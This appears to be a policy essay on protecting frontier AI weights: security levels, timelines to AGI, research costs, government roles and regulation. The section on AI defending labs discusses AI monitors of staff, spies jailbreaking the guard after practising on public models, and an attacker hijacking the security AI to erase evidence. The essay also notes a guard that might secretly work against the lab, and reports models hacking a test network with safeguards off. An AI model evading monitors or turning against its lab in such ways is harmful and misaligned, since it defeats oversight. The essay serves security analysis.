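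Much of the plan assigns agencies work they already know how to do. The National Security Agency would share its methods for finding flaws in large bodies of code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software automatically. It would also enable people without special training to use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what it should. Other agencies would map the supply chain down to shipping routes, and perhaps build a strategic reserve of critical parts.

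The buildings would come in three stages. A feasibility study would look at which existing sites the government could convert. Small pilot facilities would then run trained models but not train new ones, and in an emergency could house a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale data centres would come last. The government would own them and companies would help run them, much as they do at the national laboratories. Nevo puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars.

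The pilot stage is the most useful part for short timelines, because a secure site for one finished model is far easier to build than a secure site for training it. But the weights also need protection during training, and the full-scale sites would come only after the pilots had succeeded. Completing the three stages one after another would be hard in two to three years.

The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would also attack important AI systems every quarter, using real zero-days, physical break-ins and employees' credentials. These exercises would give a lab claiming SL5 the evidence it would otherwise lack.

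### Counting back from AGI

If the slow tasks run side by side, the longest of them sets the latest possible start. For AGI on date *D* and tasks that take *L*₁ to *Lₙ*, that is

*S* = *D* − max(*L*₁, …, *Lₙ*)

So if new chips take three years, spending more to finish the building in one year instead of two gains nothing.

The published figures are for the whole job. Only Dean's is a forecast. The others are targets, which tend to slip.

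| Basis | Time allowed | Start for AGI at the end of 2027 | At the end of 2028 | At the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, from WSL3 to WSL5 | 1 year | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
| Thiergart, 2025 talk | 1 to 2 years | End of 2025 to end of 2026 | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | End of 2028 to end of 2029 |
| Nevo's sprint | 2 to 3 years | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | End of 2025 to end of 2026 | End of 2027 to end of 2028 |
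| SL5 Task Force, from its founding to its target | About 3 to 4 years | End of 2023 to end of 2024 | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | End of 2026 to end of 2027 |

If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, only the one-year estimates leave enough time, and only if work starts now. Dean's one-year estimate also assumes that a lab starts at level 3, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not quite reached, and that the government makes the work a top priority. If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, a two-year programme would have to begin now. If it arrives at the end of 2030, there is enough time under every estimate, but none to spare under the four-year one.

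Some of the work has begun, but the Task Force's schedule fits badly with OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the option existed at the start of 2028 and OpenAI took the full six months to switch, it would reach SL5 in July, about four months late. If the option arrived at the end of 2029, the same switch would finish more than two years late.

The dates are uncertain, but starting security work too late is worse than starting too early. An early start wastes some money on shielding and chips. If a lab starts too late, it cannot make up the lost time and must choose between pausing and training a model it cannot protect.

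### What strict security costs research

Hobbhahn's colleague thought many people in AI underestimated how much strict security would slow research. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running an experiment or installing a tool, and wait again whenever a false alarm locked their workspace. They could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and would see fewer results from other teams. Some experiments would be impossible because their output might reveal too much about the weights. Rosen, the former White House official, made a similar point about isolation and restricted access.

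Tighter security could hinder safety research more than other work. There is no general theory of how to make an advanced AI safe, so most safety work consists of testing the most capable model available, which the lab would restrict most tightly. Studies of a model's inner workings are especially hard to do under these restrictions because they produce a lot of data. The colleague still considered this a small sacrifice for a company whose technology could cause extreme harm.

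Nobody has measured the slowdown. Suppose it is a fraction *c* of the lab's normal pace, and that a rival working at full speed is *L* months behind. The lead then disappears after

*L* / *c*

months. A lab that is six months ahead would keep some lead for 30 months if security cost it a fifth of its pace, but for only 12 months if it cost half.

Security should become less of a burden as AI systems take over the research. An AI system can work inside an isolated network all day, and it doesn't need to carry a phone, commute or attend conferences. Dean expected automation to let companies split their staff into small, separate groups, which would be unworkable today. But the colleague warned that a secure lab would also have to restrict its use of the latest AI models, since it could not yet trust them. The lab would then lose much of the speed that made it a target for theft.

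### Why a competing company underinvests

A company pays the full cost of strong security, but if it underinvests, other people bear much of the harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime. The flaw does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. Brundage, in *Why Security Comes First*, adds that a careless company is hard to penalize because a theft may never be discovered.

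A rough calculation shows how far a company's interest can differ from the public's. Suppose a theft would wipe out a lab's lead of *L* months, while security costs it 12*c* months of progress a year. If the lab cares only about its lead, security is worth having when it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than

12*c* / *L*

With a six-month lead and a slowdown of one-fifth, security measures would have to reduce the risk by 40 percentage points to be worthwhile for the lab. If the harm to everyone else were nine times the harm to the lab, a reduction of 4 points would be enough to justify the same measures for society as a whole. Measures that reduced the risk by between 4 and 40 points would therefore benefit the public but leave the lab worse off.

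Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, concluded shortly before the second Trump administration took office that security was even more urgent than safety, by which he meant preventing accidents. One reason is that nobody can govern a technology that thieves keep copying, or control a model that they can tamper with. The other is that security work has to start earlier. Labs may be able to automate safety research late, because a reasonably safe AI system can help design safer training for the next one. But even with very capable AI, secure chips, data centres and clearances take longer to put in place than the gap between two generations of models.

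The argument about timing is good, but it applies only to physical items with long lead times, such as chips and shielded buildings. It gives no reason to delay safety research, and Brundage would rather have labs work on security and safety at once. It also doesn't address the worst conflict between the two, which begins when the lab moves a model into the shielded building, since ordering chips and constructing the building don't stop anyone from studying the model.

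Brundage admitted that the experts might be wrong about the timeline, as many were in 2020 about COVID vaccines. But governments paid for much of the vaccine effort and removed a large part of the commercial risk. No company has a similar reason to hurry on security unless its competitors do too.

### Whether AI could do the defending

The strongest hope of moving faster is that the AI systems worth protecting could help with their own protection. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024) that cheap, tireless AI labour would make practical many precautions that take too much human work today. He described four:

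- An AI reads every command that an employee enters, and blocks the most suspicious until a person has looked at them.
- Employees lose direct control of sensitive systems and instead ask an AI administrator, in plain English, for what they need.
- AI writes detailed permissions for each program, a job so tedious that few organisations outside the military do it.
- AI investigates every automatic alert, where human staff have time for only a few.

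The second precaution hinders a skilled spy, who may be able to hide an attack in a carefully written command but would struggle to hide it in a simple request.

An employee could try to deceive the AI guard with a jailbreak. Shlegeris replied that a spy cannot safely practise on the real system, because the first failed attempt might get them dismissed. If the guard caught half of all attempts, a spy who needed five tries would go undetected about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). But the spy's handlers could practise on similar public models first, so the spy might need fewer tries.

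Commenters raised objections that still apply. AI cannot monitor activity that the lab does not record, and complete records are expensive. An employee who knows that one program is monitored can often do the same thing through another. Good access control also requires persuading people to work with fewer privileges, and engineers at a fast-moving lab may threaten to leave for a competitor. One commenter feared that an attacker who took control of the security AI could use it to delete evidence of the attack and accuse the honest employee who had noticed it.

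Shlegeris was very unsure how much the precautions would reduce the overall risk, and he assumed that the guard was not secretly working against the lab. But his proposals no longer look remote. In 2024 he believed that labs had no plans for such measures, and Anthropic has since introduced its AI supervisor. It watches Claude more than it watches the staff, but a lab could use much the same system for both.

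Dean's one-year forecast relies on this kind of help. Most respondents to a workshop poll on the difficulty of SL5 thought reaching it would take top-priority government help and more than six months. That is weak evidence for a one-year forecast, because it is equally consistent with a five-year one. Dean expected China to reach SL5 a few months before the United States, partly because China's national project would occupy a single zone while American data centres are scattered.

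AI can review code and read logs, but it cannot make concrete set faster or change a chip that has already left the factory. It could shorten the wait only if better software made some of the hardware unnecessary. If AI could remove nearly all zero-days, or prove that a small, crucial program had no flaws, a lab might be safe with less special hardware. The lab would still have to guard against bribed employees and people who take servers apart.

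### AI makes attack cheaper too

The same abilities help intruders. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many defensive best practices. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

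Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

After twelve successes in a row, the true success rate on this network is at least 0.05^(1/12), or about 78 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. As of April, no model except Claude Mythos Preview had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer".

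Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI stresses that it switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No defenders were watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A frontier lab has a security team that looks for intruders, and at SL3 or above it should also have much stronger barriers around the weights.

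*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly better at evasion, scoring 52 per cent against Sol's 51. If evasion keeps lagging, watchful defenders will matter more, and Zero Energy had no such defenders. However, Irregular tested the earlier Astra, and OpenAI could not rule out that even this model met its "Critical" threshold for attacks on hardened systems.

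Real attacks have changed more slowly. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers worked faster and at lower cost, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access. But they exploited only familiar weaknesses, and their tools let them do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do.

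Defenders benefit as well. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in October the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core. But attackers can learn from each published fix where to look for the flaw in systems that have not yet installed it. At a thousand fixes a month, an organisation that takes two weeks to install each one would have more than 450 known flaws open at any time, if all of them affected it. Most would not, but this backlog is why finding flaws faster does not help a defender who installs fixes at the old speed.

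Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects this delay to favour attackers. An attacker can let an AI agent try things and accept some breakage, but a defender who does the same may bring down the company's own systems. Labs should suffer less from this than most organisations because they have the best models first and understand them well. But they also move faster and use many agents with access to valuable systems.

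### What a level means when hacking is cheap

RAND describes its attackers partly by budget. An amateur (OC1) has up to $1,000, enough for five typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy, and a professional (OC2) has up to $10,000, enough for 59. Each run did work that until recently would have needed a skilled team.

The comparison overstates the present danger, because an amateur cannot buy Astra with its safeguards off. The risk is that someone steals or publishes a similar model. Still, an attacker's budget is no longer a reliable measure of the expertise they can use. A security level defined by an attacker's budget therefore has to require stronger defenses every year to protect against attackers with that budget.

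AI helps most with attacks that use software flaws, stolen passwords or deceptive messages. It helps much less with intercepting a shipment of chips, getting a spy hired or walking past a guard, so the higher levels still describe capabilities that only states have. States that add AI to their other resources also become stronger, but their advantage over criminals in ordinary hacking may shrink.

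This strengthens the case for the slow, physical defences in SL5. AI can do least to speed these up, but they are also the most likely to last. An intruder cannot send more than 25 kilobits per second through a cable limited to that rate, though better compression would let them fit more information into it. A network with no outside connection rules out whole classes of attack that AI has made easier. Measures that depend on software having few flaws may need replacing each time a better model appears.

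### What governments could supply or require

Governments have security resources that labs cannot buy. They can brief security staff on secret threats and check applicants against intelligence files. The US government also has higher-grade network encryption devices than private companies can normally get, and a programme of trusted chip factories for its contractors. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs might get access to some of these resources through classified contracts, or that Congress might have to pass new laws.

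Thiergart also proposed rewards, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules, for companies that reach a given security level. These would appeal to labs that are short of electricity and data centres, and would give labs a reason to invest in security, since a secure lab could grow faster than a careless one instead of slower.

Existing laws require much less than SL5. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how a company can comply. Under the code, the company names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders, and takes account of what its models can do. The code does not set a RAND level or expressly require protection against states. Anthropic has signed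 the code, but its own security claims exclude insiders with access to the weights. Whether those claims are consistent with the code depends on which insiders the code covers.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. A company can comply by describing modest protections and providing them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of a secure data centre.

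The two also differ on theft. The European code calls for companies to report a serious breach, including the copying of weights, within five days of learning of it. SB 53 requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a spy agency copied a model and used it quietly, the lab would probably have no duty to report the theft in California, even if it found out.

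A law requiring every lab to meet the same security level would remove the competitive disadvantage of slowing down first, at least among the companies it covers. It would not shorten the time needed to make chips and construct buildings. If SL5 takes three years to reach, lawmakers who want labs to meet it by the end of 2030 have to pass the requirement by the end of 2027, before they know whether the AGI forecasts are right.
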